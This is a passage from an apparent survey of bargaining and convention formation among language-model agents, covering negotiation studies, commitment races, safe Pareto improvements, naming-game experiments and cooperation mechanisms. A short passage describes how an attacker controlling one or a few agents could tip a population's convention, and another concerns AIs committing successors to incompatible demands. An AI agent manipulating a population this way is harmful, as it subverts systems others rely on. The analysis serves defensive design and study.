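Language-model agents can also bargain in ordinary language. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested them in supply-chain negotiations where the parties had private information. It compared them with a game-theoretic benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both.

| | Language-model agents | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
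| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 95.4% | 100% |
| The same, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The agents almost always reached agreement, but they lost about a third of the possible gains, mostly by taking too long, so the agreement rate alone would overstate how well they did. More capable models reached agreement more reliably and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Counting the losses from delay made the difference between tiers of models much smaller.

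Agreement was rarer in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), where driving agents agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4%). Agents with fairness-oriented goals generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive agents. Agents also agreed less often when traffic was equally dense on both sides than when it was denser on one. This may be because unequal traffic gives the agents an obvious reason to let one side go first.

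The same study found that tough language didn't necessarily prevent a deal. When one agent pushed, the other often pushed back, whether or not the two later agreed. But it more often lowered its bid while doing so in negotiations that succeeded, and more often raised it in those that failed. These correlations don't show that lower bids caused the agreements, but they suggest that designers should monitor agents' bids as well as their tone.

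The agents' language and role may also matter. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) describes a design that can separate these effects. Each of four models bargains with each of the other three, in both roles, in four languages and three games. Running every combination 30 times gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 30 = 4,320 negotiations. The measures include how often the second player accepts and how the agents divide the gains.

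*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports 1,644 model calls across four studies, but its comparison of rules uses only 18 games, so the comparison is small despite the many calls. The paper correctly bases its statistics on paired games rather than calls, since calls within a game are not independent.

### The race to commit first

An agent may do better by committing early than by negotiating. If the first company publicly locks its agent into using A, and the second company sees this in time, the first gets 4 instead of the 3 it would expect from a coin flip. The second company can do the same with B, so each wants to commit before the other.

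Two agents may commit to incompatible demands before either learns that the other has committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a disputed resource. This can happen if commitments take time to verify.

Racing to commit first makes a collision more likely. Suppose each company commits at a random moment within an hour, and the other needs six minutes to verify that commitment. The chance that both commit before either can verify the other's commitment is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If both hurry and commit within the first twelve minutes, the chance is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Companies that hurry also commit with less information about their partner and its idea of fairness.

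Commitments can help if they are conditional. In the prisoner's dilemma, each principal could tell its agent to cooperate only if the other agent has the same instruction. In the two-format game, the companies would still have to choose which format to write into the instruction, as they would with a contract.

### Making disagreement less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for improvements that don't require anyone to decide which equilibrium is fair. They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each asks a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give it up. By default both countries raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both commissions then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

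The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no army, but to bargain as if incompatible demands were as bad as war. The payoffs in the table are illustrative.

| Decisions | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions use in the new game | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
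| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Nothing changes if they would have agreed, and both countries are now better off if they would have gone to war, so nobody has to estimate how likely war was. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change of instructions a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the default.

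The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The representatives have no interests that conflict with their principals'.
- The principals' instructions are public and binding, and each can depend on the other's. Otherwise one country could agree to disarm and then send an army.
- The representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the partner does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
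- The representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if one can be turned into the other by renaming the options and changing the units or zero point of each player's payoffs.

The last assumption is the least certain for trained agents. Hayler and colleagues found that renaming the options in Cat and Dog changed how most language models played. Even for ideal agents, the assumption rules out little in a game with many symmetries. As stated in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), it requires only that some renaming maps the outcome of one game to the outcome of the other, so it doesn't determine which format the agents will use in the matching game.

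Sometimes one principal can make the improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and must choose which of two projects to work on. The second robot manages the resource and wastes effort guarding it, because the first is tempted to steal. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the second no longer needs to guard it. The robots may still disagree about the project, but they work more efficiently whichever they choose.

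Such improvements can be hard to find. Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. The problem becomes easy if the principals can give their representatives new options that lead to any payoffs achievable in the original game.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to people who choose a game for others to play. If they can offer either Chicken or $5 for each player, the better choice depends on how the players would resolve Chicken. For some other pairs of games, one can show that the first game's outcome would be at least as good as the second's without knowing either outcome. A designer could compare negotiation procedures this way.

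### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

The companies could apply the method to the two-format game by letting their agents bargain as usual but replacing any mismatch with a fallback. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. If the fallback is the fair coin, a mismatch gives payoffs of (3, 1.5) instead of (0, 0), and every other outcome stays the same.

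But the fallback may change the bargaining. If the companies know about it, the first can get at least 3 by insisting on A but only 2 by giving way, and the second can get at least 1.5 by insisting on B but only 1 by giving way. Both then build agents that refuse to give way, and the first company is worse off whenever the agents would otherwise have settled on A. The instruction to bargain as if a mismatch were worth nothing would prevent this, but only if each company can check that the fallback hasn't raised the other's demands.

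The Center on Long-Term Risk, which promotes research on safe Pareto improvements, discusses this objection. One response is to require that an agent make the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the arrangement, so that the partner can't weaken its own bargaining position by joining. A stricter requirement is that the agent demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its partner wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its partner takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the partner wouldn't, meets only the first requirement. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter one is necessary.

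Another response is to make the fallback worth less. The Center describes a 2024 result under which each agent prefers to join an arrangement that leaves every agent at least as well off as if it had given in completely. In the two-format game, this means a fallback worth at least 2 to the first company and 1 to the second. A fallback worth exactly that much gives neither company a reason to insist when the other insists, but it is worth a third less than the fair coin. The result assumes that agents commit simultaneously, that they can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and that they don't expect partners who stay out to bargain harder against those who join.

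An agent may also commit itself early in a way that rules out such arrangements later. One proposed arrangement is a surrogate goal, in which an agent gives its successor a new goal that its principal doesn't care about, so that others threaten this goal instead of what the principal values. If a developer, for good safety reasons, forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, it may unintentionally rule out surrogate goals when nobody is available to approve them.

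Finally, the companies have to choose among safe Pareto improvements. Replacing every mismatch with A would be safe, since both companies prefer (4, 1) to (0, 0). Replacing every mismatch with B would also be safe. The first company prefers A as the fallback, and the second prefers B. If each insists on its own, the agents mismatch and have no agreed fallback. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it has the same structure as the two-format game.

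## How populations settle on conventions and replace them

Two companies' agents may end up with a convention even if the companies can't agree on a format or on a fair rule for choosing one. If many agents meet repeatedly and each does what would have worked well in recent meetings, the whole population can settle on a pattern that nobody chose. The pattern depends on the payoffs, the agents' mistakes and who meets whom.

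### Agents that reply to recent play and sometimes err

Two papers from 1993 introduced the standard model. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a population in which successful strategies spread while random "mutations" keep disturbing the process. In Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, players drawn at random from a large population choose the best reply to a sample of what others did in the past, and occasionally make a mistake. They need no common knowledge and very little rationality.

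Suppose twenty agents play the stag hunt in every round. Joining is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 75% likely to join, so each agent joins if more than fifteen of the twenty joined in the last round and works alone if fewer than fifteen did. If no agent makes a mistake, the first round determines which convention they settle on. All twenty join from the second round on if sixteen joined in the first, and none do if only fourteen joined.

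Now give each agent a 5% chance in every round of doing the opposite of what it should.

1. If everyone joins, at least six agents must err in the same round to bring the number of joiners below fifteen. This happens about once in 3,000 rounds.
2. If everyone works alone, at least sixteen must err in the same round to bring the number above fifteen. This happens about once in 160 quadrillion rounds.

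The population therefore works alone almost all the time, although everyone would earn more by joining. The shares are about the same in a larger population, where a quarter of the agents must err together to move the population away from joining, and three quarters to move it away from working alone. Rarer errors make the population work alone even more of the time, because the chance of six simultaneous errors shrinks with the sixth power of the error rate and the chance of sixteen with the sixteenth. Working alone is the stochastically stable convention, meaning that the population follows it almost all the time as errors become very rare. It is also the risk-dominant convention, and in every symmetric game with two agents and two options the risk-dominant convention is the stochastically stable one.

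In the two-format game, the two conventions are again equally hard to leave when a large group of the first company's agents meets a large group of the second's. If everyone uses A, the easiest way to leave it is for a third of the first company's agents to use B by mistake. The second company's agents need a 2/3 chance of meeting A to keep using it, so they switch to B, and the first company's agents follow. If everyone uses B, the easiest way to leave it is for a third of the second company's agents to use A by mistake, since the first company's agents prefer A once their chance of meeting it exceeds 1/3. If the second company got 1.05 from A instead of 1, leaving A would take mistakes by 34.4% of the first company's agents, while leaving B would still take a third of the second company's, so A would be stochastically stable.

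This account assumes that agents revise their choices at different times. If they all revised at once after such a disturbance, the first company's agents would switch to B while the second company's switched back to A, and the two groups would keep swapping formats without ever matching.

### How long is the long run?

A population that starts with everyone joining will eventually leave that convention, but the wait may be longer than the system's lifetime. With twenty agents, lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% raises the average wait from 3,000 rounds to about 29 million. With a hundred agents and an error rate of 5%, the average wait is about 370 billion rounds. For a designer of such a population, the convention it happens to reach first therefore matters far more than the stochastically stable one.

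Waits are much shorter if agents respond only to their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the hundred agents form a ring and each responds to the two beside it. An agent with one neighbour who joins and one who works alone sees a 50% chance that a neighbour will join. This is below the 75% needed for joining to be worthwhile, so the agent works alone. Two adjacent agents who mistakenly work alone in the same round are therefore enough to convert the ring, because each gives the other a reason to continue and the agents on either side follow. With 5% errors, such a pair appears about once in five rounds, and its choice spreads around the ring within roughly fifty more. A run of joiners shrinks from both ends. Local contact makes the long-run prediction relevant to real systems, but in the stag hunt it also brings the population to the worse convention sooner.

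### Can the errors be chosen to select anything?

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) showed that the prediction depends almost entirely on the assumption that agents err equally often whatever the rest of the population is doing.

In one example, two agents get 8 each if both choose the first option and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a large population, 40% must err to leave the better convention and 60% to leave the worse one, so if error rates are equal, the population spends nearly all its time at the worse one. But if the errors represent experiments, agents who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. Suppose they err at a small rate ε^a near the better convention and ε near the worse one. In a population of N agents, the chance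 of leaving the better convention is roughly ε^(0.4aN), and the chance of leaving the worse one is roughly ε^(0.6N). If a is greater than 1.5, the population spends nearly all its time at the better convention.

For the stag hunt, a has to be greater than 3. If agents err one time in ten when everyone works alone, they must err less than one time in a thousand when everyone joins. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that for any long-run outcome that is possible without errors, some set of small error rates makes the population spend almost all its time at that outcome. This includes any strict equilibrium, in which each agent has a single best reply.

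One reply is that the error rates have to differ greatly for the prediction to change. Bergin and Lipman themselves point out that the original prediction essentially holds if the rate near one convention is always a fixed multiple of the rate near the other, such as a tenth, because both rates then shrink together.

Theorists have also replied by explaining where errors come from. In a model that Lawrence Blume published in 1993, agents revise one at a time, and a mistake becomes exponentially rarer as the loss from making it rises. If everyone is in the joint project, the first agent to leave loses 1, and each later one loses less, until a quarter have left and leaving loses nothing. If everyone works alone, the first agent to join loses 3, and the loss reaches zero only when three quarters have joined. In a population of N agents, the losses total N/8 for the switch to working alone and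 9N/8 for the switch to the joint project. Working alone is therefore more secure than a simple count of errors suggests, because the ratio of total losses is 9 to 1, while the ratio of error counts is 3 to 1.

Agents that experiment when they are dissatisfied can therefore favour joining, while agents that avoid mistakes with large losses favour working alone, and both kinds of behaviour are plausible. Bergin and Lipman conclude that a theorist needs a model of errors before making a prediction. A designer of software agents has an easier task, and can count how often the agents depart from their best reply under each convention.

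### The naming game

In the stag hunt, the payoffs drive the population toward one convention. When all conventions are equally good, as with names, the usual model is the naming game. A population needs a name for an object, and each agent keeps an initially empty list of the names it has heard.

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a name picked at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents one.
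3. If the hearer doesn't have that name, it adds the name to its list.
4. If the hearer does have it, both agents delete every other name.

Suppose the speaker's list is "fep, dax" and the hearer's is "dax". If the speaker says "fep", the hearer adds it and both know two names. If the speaker says "dax", both keep only "dax". The number of names grows at first, then the names spread, and finally one replaces the rest. When the names do not differ, chance determines which one remains.

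### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) ran a version of this game with four models: Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each population, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. The two agents in a pair each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

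Every model's populations agreed on one letter. Three of the four models took about fifteen rounds, and the older Llama-2 took longer. In each round, an agent takes part in about one or two meetings. Groups of up to 200 Llama-3 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters. In the one run for which Ashery and colleagues plot the competing letters, several were about equally popular at first and then one quickly took over, as the naming game predicts.

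However, chance alone did not determine which conventions won. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to the letters Q and M. Agents with no history chose each letter about half the time, but the populations settled on one letter more often than the other.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Populations that settled on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 40 | 0 |
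| Llama-2 | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

The evidence of bias in Claude is weak, since forty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The Llama models are clearly biased on this pair of letters. On another pair, F and J, Llama-3 settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

The bias comes from how agents react to their histories, so a test of single agents without a history would have missed it. After one mismatch, a Llama-3.1 agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter. If its next partner uses the letter the agent has just dropped, the agent has failed with both. Agents that chose Q and then M, and failed both times, chose M next 55% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, agents that failed with M and then Q would choose M next 45% of the time, but they chose it 85% of the time. By the third interaction,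 agents chose M 56% of the time on average, and later meetings amplified this lead until everyone used M.

Critics have asked whether models in such studies coordinate or just repeat naming experiments from their training data. Ashery and colleagues answer that the payoffs favour no letter, so an agent cannot predict which one will win from knowledge of the experiment. That is a good answer about the choice of letter, but a model could still have learned from its training data to copy its partner. The source of the habit matters little to a designer who only wants agents to agree, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to use them as stand-ins for people.

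### Group size and bias

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied the same game with pairs of socially sensitive words. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities to study populations far too large to run directly.

Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created one where there was none. A single Llama-3.1 agent leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned toward "gay". Populations of different models could also settle on different words from almost the same starting point. Given "her" and "his", populations of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while those of Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o settled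 on "his".

Larger populations made the result more certain. With "White" and "African", the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. A few early coincidences can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group they average out, and any small tendency in how agents respond to their histories decides the outcome. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues also found two word pairs on which large Llama populations often failed to agree. A designer who tests twenty agents and deploys two thousand may therefore find that the larger group settles on a different convention or fails to settle on one.

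### Do the agents negotiate, or start with the same favourite?

Agents can agree quickly without influencing each other much if they all start out preferring the same option. When Llama-3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they mostly began with A, and their populations always settled on it.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) looked for this effect with open-weight models. In the basic version of his naming game, 24 agents all saw the same ten names in the same order, and conventions seemed to form from a shared starting preference rather than negotiation. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, populations of seven of the eight models tested still agreed but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and populations of the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

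The basic version therefore made coordination look easier than it was. The order of the list may not explain all of the difference, because Bin Tareaf also changed how the program handled unreadable answers. The basic version replaced them with the first name on the list, which also pushed agents toward the same name, while the new version replaced them with a random name. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters for every agent at every meeting, so their populations' agreement can't have come from a shared order.

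### Whose convention wins in a mixed group?

Agents from different companies will often run on different models. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed eight agents each of a large, a medium and a small model from one family. They filled each agent's memory with twenty copies of a meaningless label, a different one for each model. In each interaction, a speaker said a label and a listener added it to its memory in place of the oldest. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

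The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In every family, the most capable model's label won most often and the smallest model's least often. In groups of two models, where chance would give 50%, the larger model's label won 67% of the time for GPT-5 and for Google's Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. In groups of three similarly sized models from different families, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to chance.

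Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model repeats the majority label in its memory. They give each model a strength w and describe the share x of a label k by

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ(wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²),

where wₖ is the strength of the model that began with the label, the sum runs over all labels, and τ measures time in units of one complete turnover of an agent's memory. A label spreads if its share multiplied by its strength is above the average for all labels, weighted by their shares. For Gemma 4, they estimate strengths of 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only those two labels are in use, the larger model's label grows whenever its share is above 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42%. From an even start it should win, while the smaller model's label would need 58%. Real trials are noisier than the equation, so the smaller model sometimes wins anyway.

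This would mean that when two companies prefer different conventions, the one with the larger model tends to get its convention adopted, even though that convention is no better. The study does not test this case directly, because none of its agents stood to gain more from one label than from another.

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, found that some groups with mixed model families stayed divided over which label to use, even though agents from different families met often and the same models agreed among themselves. An agent can see another group's label many times without adopting it.

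### How a committed minority replaces a convention

A large enough group of agents that always uses the same alternative name can overturn an established convention. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports a critical share of about 10% in the ordinary naming game and about 7% if only the hearer updates its list.

Below the critical share, the change stalls. If 5% of the agents are committed, the population settles, on average, with about 89% knowing only the old name, 6% knowing both and fewer than 1% converted. Agents who learn the new name soon meet someone who uses the old one and drop the new one. Above 10%, enough agents know both names for the new one to keep spreading.

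People seem harder to shift to a new convention. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues had 194 people play an online naming game in ten groups, and added committed participants who promoted a new name. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports that in a model fitted to the experiment, the critical share of committed participants was about 25%. Bin Tareaf says the observed change occurred at a share between 21% and 25%. Ten groups are too few to fix a threshold precisely. Estimates vary much more outside the laboratory. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) cites figures of 30% to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, where people have more at stake than in a naming game. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20–30%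 as typical but notes that the threshold depends on the network and on how people think.

Ashery and colleagues ran the same test on their language-model populations, starting from complete agreement on Q or M. The table shows the smallest committed group that changed the convention.

| Model | Population | To replace M, the favoured letter | To replace Q | Runs per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48 | 6 agents (12.5%) | 1 agent (2%) | 3 |
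| Llama-3.1 | 24 | 10 agents (42%) | none needed | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 agents (21%) | 5 agents (21%) | 10 |
| Llama-2 | 24 | 16 agents (67%) | 11 agents (46%) | 10 |

Llama-3.1 populations that began with Q abandoned it without any outside pressure. Claude, which had shown the weakest preference between the letters, was equally hard to move in both directions and came close to the human figure. The Llama-3 results are the least certain, because they rest on three runs and on agents that remembered three interactions instead of five. For most models the test ended after thirty rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded later. All the figures come from one pair of letters.

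The share of agents someone must control to change the behaviour of a population of language models therefore depends on which convention the agents already favour. An attacker who knows that convention may need only one agent to push the population toward it, while a designer who wants to replace it may have to control most of the population.

### What a designer can set

**Memory.** Longer memory makes a convention harder to overturn. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its recent partners used, and let x be the share of all choices that are the new name. An agent that remembers three partners uses the new name with probability 3x² − 2x³, the chance that at least two of the three did. If a share c of the population is committed, x settles where

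x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³).

When c is below 1/9, this has a solution with x below 1/4, where the change stalls. Above 1/9, the only solution is x = 1, so everyone switches.

| Partners each agent remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any, however small |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| Very many | Nearly 50% |

This calculation assumes a large population with random meetings and no favourite name, so it can't predict the results for Llama. But it does show that the memory that helps agents resist a hostile minority also makes them resist a useful correction.

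Agents need some memory to agree. In Saab and Abdallah's experiments with groups of ten agents, none of the 45 runs without past interactions in the prompt ended in agreement. With three or ten past interactions in the prompt, all 90 runs reached full agreement at some point, though not all kept it. Groups of Qwen2.5-14B still agreed at the end in five of nine runs when they remembered three interactions, but in only one of nine with ten. Longer memory also takes longer to overwrite. In the mixed groups of Minegishi and colleagues, doubling the memory length multiplied the number of interactions before agreement by 1.5 to 1.9.

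In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed sixteen agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours. Four of the networks had short paths between agents and little clustering, and the other four were more centralised or clustered. In 432 runs, longer memory made agents settle more slowly in the first group and faster in the second, but the clustered networks were settling into several local conventions instead of one. Agents that linked different clusters coordinated less well than others because their neighbours used different names.

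Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. One rule, in which agents respond to what their partners have recently done, described the choices well. This suggests that models in such games behave much like Young's hypothetical players.

Many systems decide while running which agents talk to each other. Saab and Abdallah tested a rule that paired only agents with similar preferences among the labels. Among runs with memory, 21 of 126 ended in agreement under this rule, compared with 31 when the same agents took part in each round but met random partners, and 78 when the same number of conversations was spread over the whole group. The rule reduced agreement partly by keeping different conventions apart, but more by leaving some agents without a partner for long periods. A system that routes tasks to like-minded agents can therefore split a population that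 would otherwise agree. Sparse connections also change how large a committed minority must be to take over, as Zhang (2013) found in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*.

If a model favours names near the top of a list, presenting the options in a fixed order gives those names an advantage. The model may also prefer some familiar names because of its training. Shuffling the list for each agent removes the first bias, and using random strings as names reduces the second. Neither removes the bias that develops from the agents' past interactions. Ashery and colleagues tested pairs of random strings between which individual agents had almost no preference, and populations still favoured one string in each pair.

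If it matters which convention wins, the designer can instead fill every agent's memory with the desired one before the agents meet. This works only if the population then keeps that convention, and Llama-3.1 agents that started from Q did not. To check, a designer can start several populations of the planned deployment size in full agreement and let them run before adding any committed agents.

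## Giving agents a reason to keep a cooperative convention

A committed minority can overturn a convention even if no ordinary agent gains by breaking it. Other patterns of behaviour, such as staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma, are fragile because every agent would gain by breaking them. Staying silent can become a convention only if something in the setting removes the gain from confessing, which a cooperation mechanism does without changing what the agents want.

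*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such mechanisms: contracts, repetition, reputation and mediation. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

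Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever its partner does. Tewolde and colleagues point out that defecting remains the better choice even if the agents can exchange non-binding messages, one can commit to its action first, or both can see a shared random signal. All three can help agents choose between formats A and B, but the difficulty here is the incentive to defect.

### Contracts

Suppose the agents sign a contract under which any agent that cooperates collects 2 from its partner. If both cooperate, the payments cancel. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector gets 3 − 2 = 1.

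| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **First agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. Any payment above 1 would also make cooperating the better choice, and neither agent pays anything as long as both obey the contract.

A contract requires someone who can observe the actions and enforce the payment, and the agents must have something to pay with that both value. How the contract is made also matters. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each agent makes them on its own. Later researchers have therefore studied contracts that take effect only when the agents accept them.

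Contracts can also create outcomes that the original game doesn't offer. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 for itself or do a job that earns it nothing and earns its partner 10. If the partner promises to pay 5 for the job, each gets 5. But any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both better off than no contract, so the agents have to bargain over the amount.

### Repetition

Agents that will meet again can do without a contract. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that another round follows, and that both agents use a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. An agent that always cooperates expects

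2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

while an agent that defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. With δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. With δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.3 and defecting about 3.7, so the threat fails. The calculation is the same if the game never ends but each agent values the next round at δ times the present one, in which case δ is called the discount factor.

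The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round because the others could not respond afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

Repetition also requires that agents meet again, recognise each other and observe what happened. Some of the most important games do not repeat, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war. They suggest that agents facing a single dangerous encounter might prepare by taking turns to give up options, each checking that the other has done so before continuing. Even when games repeat, cooperation can collapse. In a 2015 model by Catherine Moon and Vincent Conitzer, news of a defection spreads through a social network and other agents punish the defector too. As conditions in the model gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain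 cooperation fell abruptly from everyone to no one.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Grim trigger works badly when agents make mistakes. If each agent does the opposite of what it intends in 1% of rounds, someone defects by accident after about 50 rounds on average, and the agents never return to cooperating.

Tit for tat, a strategy made famous by Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. If two agents use it and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. In the long run each cooperates only half the time, no matter how rare mistakes are.

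An agent can instead be generous and sometimes cooperate after its partner defects. It can also be contrite, which means that after defecting by mistake it accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. The table shows the long-run averages when both agents use the same strategy and err 1% of the time.

| Strategy | Share of rounds in which an agent cooperates | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
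| Grim trigger | 1% | 1.01 |
| Tit for tat | 50% | 1.50 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one defection in four | 96% | 1.96 |
| Contrite tit for tat | about 98% | about 1.98 |

Too much generosity invites exploitation. An agent that defects against a generous partner gains 1 now and, unless the partner forgives it, loses 2 in the next round. If the partner forgives with probability g and δ is 0.8, retaliation deters defection only if 0.8 × 2 × (1 − g) is at least 1, so g can be at most 37.5%. Contrition avoids this problem but requires the agent to know that it made a mistake. If the partner misread a cooperative action as a defection, the agent has no reason to be contrite and treats the retaliation as unprovoked.

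In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod reported that generosity was highly effective against strategies that had not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition was even more effective against strategies that had. The best way to forgive therefore depends on how the partner forgives, and developers working separately may choose differently.

Agents can also punish a defection for a fixed number of rounds. With δ = 0.8, the offender loses 0.8 from one round in which both defect, which is less than the 1 it gained. It loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 from two such rounds, which is enough to make defecting unprofitable.

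Agents that can talk may also apologise. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tests when language-model agents apologise, whether they then cooperate and how their opponents respond. The researchers tell two copies of a model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma went, and let each see whether the other apologises before both choose again. Each scenario stands alone, so the experiment can measure the immediate response to an apology but not whether apologies sustain a long relationship. A selfish agent has no reason to mean an apology that doesn't lower its payoff. A contrite agent's behaviour is more convincing because accepting the retaliation lowers its payoff by 2.

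### Punishments the agents would rather renegotiate

Talking can also weaken a threat. Once two grim-trigger agents have begun to punish, each gets 1 per round, and both would prefer to forget the defection and return to cooperating, which gives each of them 2. If they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters them, because either agent can defect, apologise and propose a fresh start.

Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin introduced renegotiation-proof equilibrium to deal with this problem. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) defines a weak form. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the agents' strategies remain in equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Such an equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leads to a continuation that is better for every agent than the continuation after some other history. Grim trigger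 fails this test because, with δ = 0.8, cooperating for ever is worth 10 to each agent and punishing for ever is worth 5.

The definition implies that an agent must do at least as well while punishing its partner as it would if both had kept cooperating. The agents can achieve this by making the offender pay:

1. Both cooperate until one defects.
2. In the next round the offender cooperates while its partner defects, so the offender gets 0 and the partner gets 3.
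3. If the offender has done this, both return to cooperating. If it has not, it must do so in the following round.

With δ = 0.8, defecting once is worth 3 + 0 + 0.64 × 10 = 9.4, compared with 10 for continuing to cooperate. An offender that accepts the punishment expects 0.8 × 10 = 8, while delaying it by a round is worth 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4. The punisher expects 3 + 8 = 11, so it won't agree to cancel the punishment. These incentives hold for any δ of at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

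A renegotiation-proof equilibrium can still be a bad one. If both agents always defect, every history leads to the same continuation, so they never have a better one to return to. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* notes that repeating any single-round equilibrium is renegotiation-proof for this reason.

### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still cooperate if each can see how its partner has treated others. Tewolde and colleagues use a rule that Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest.

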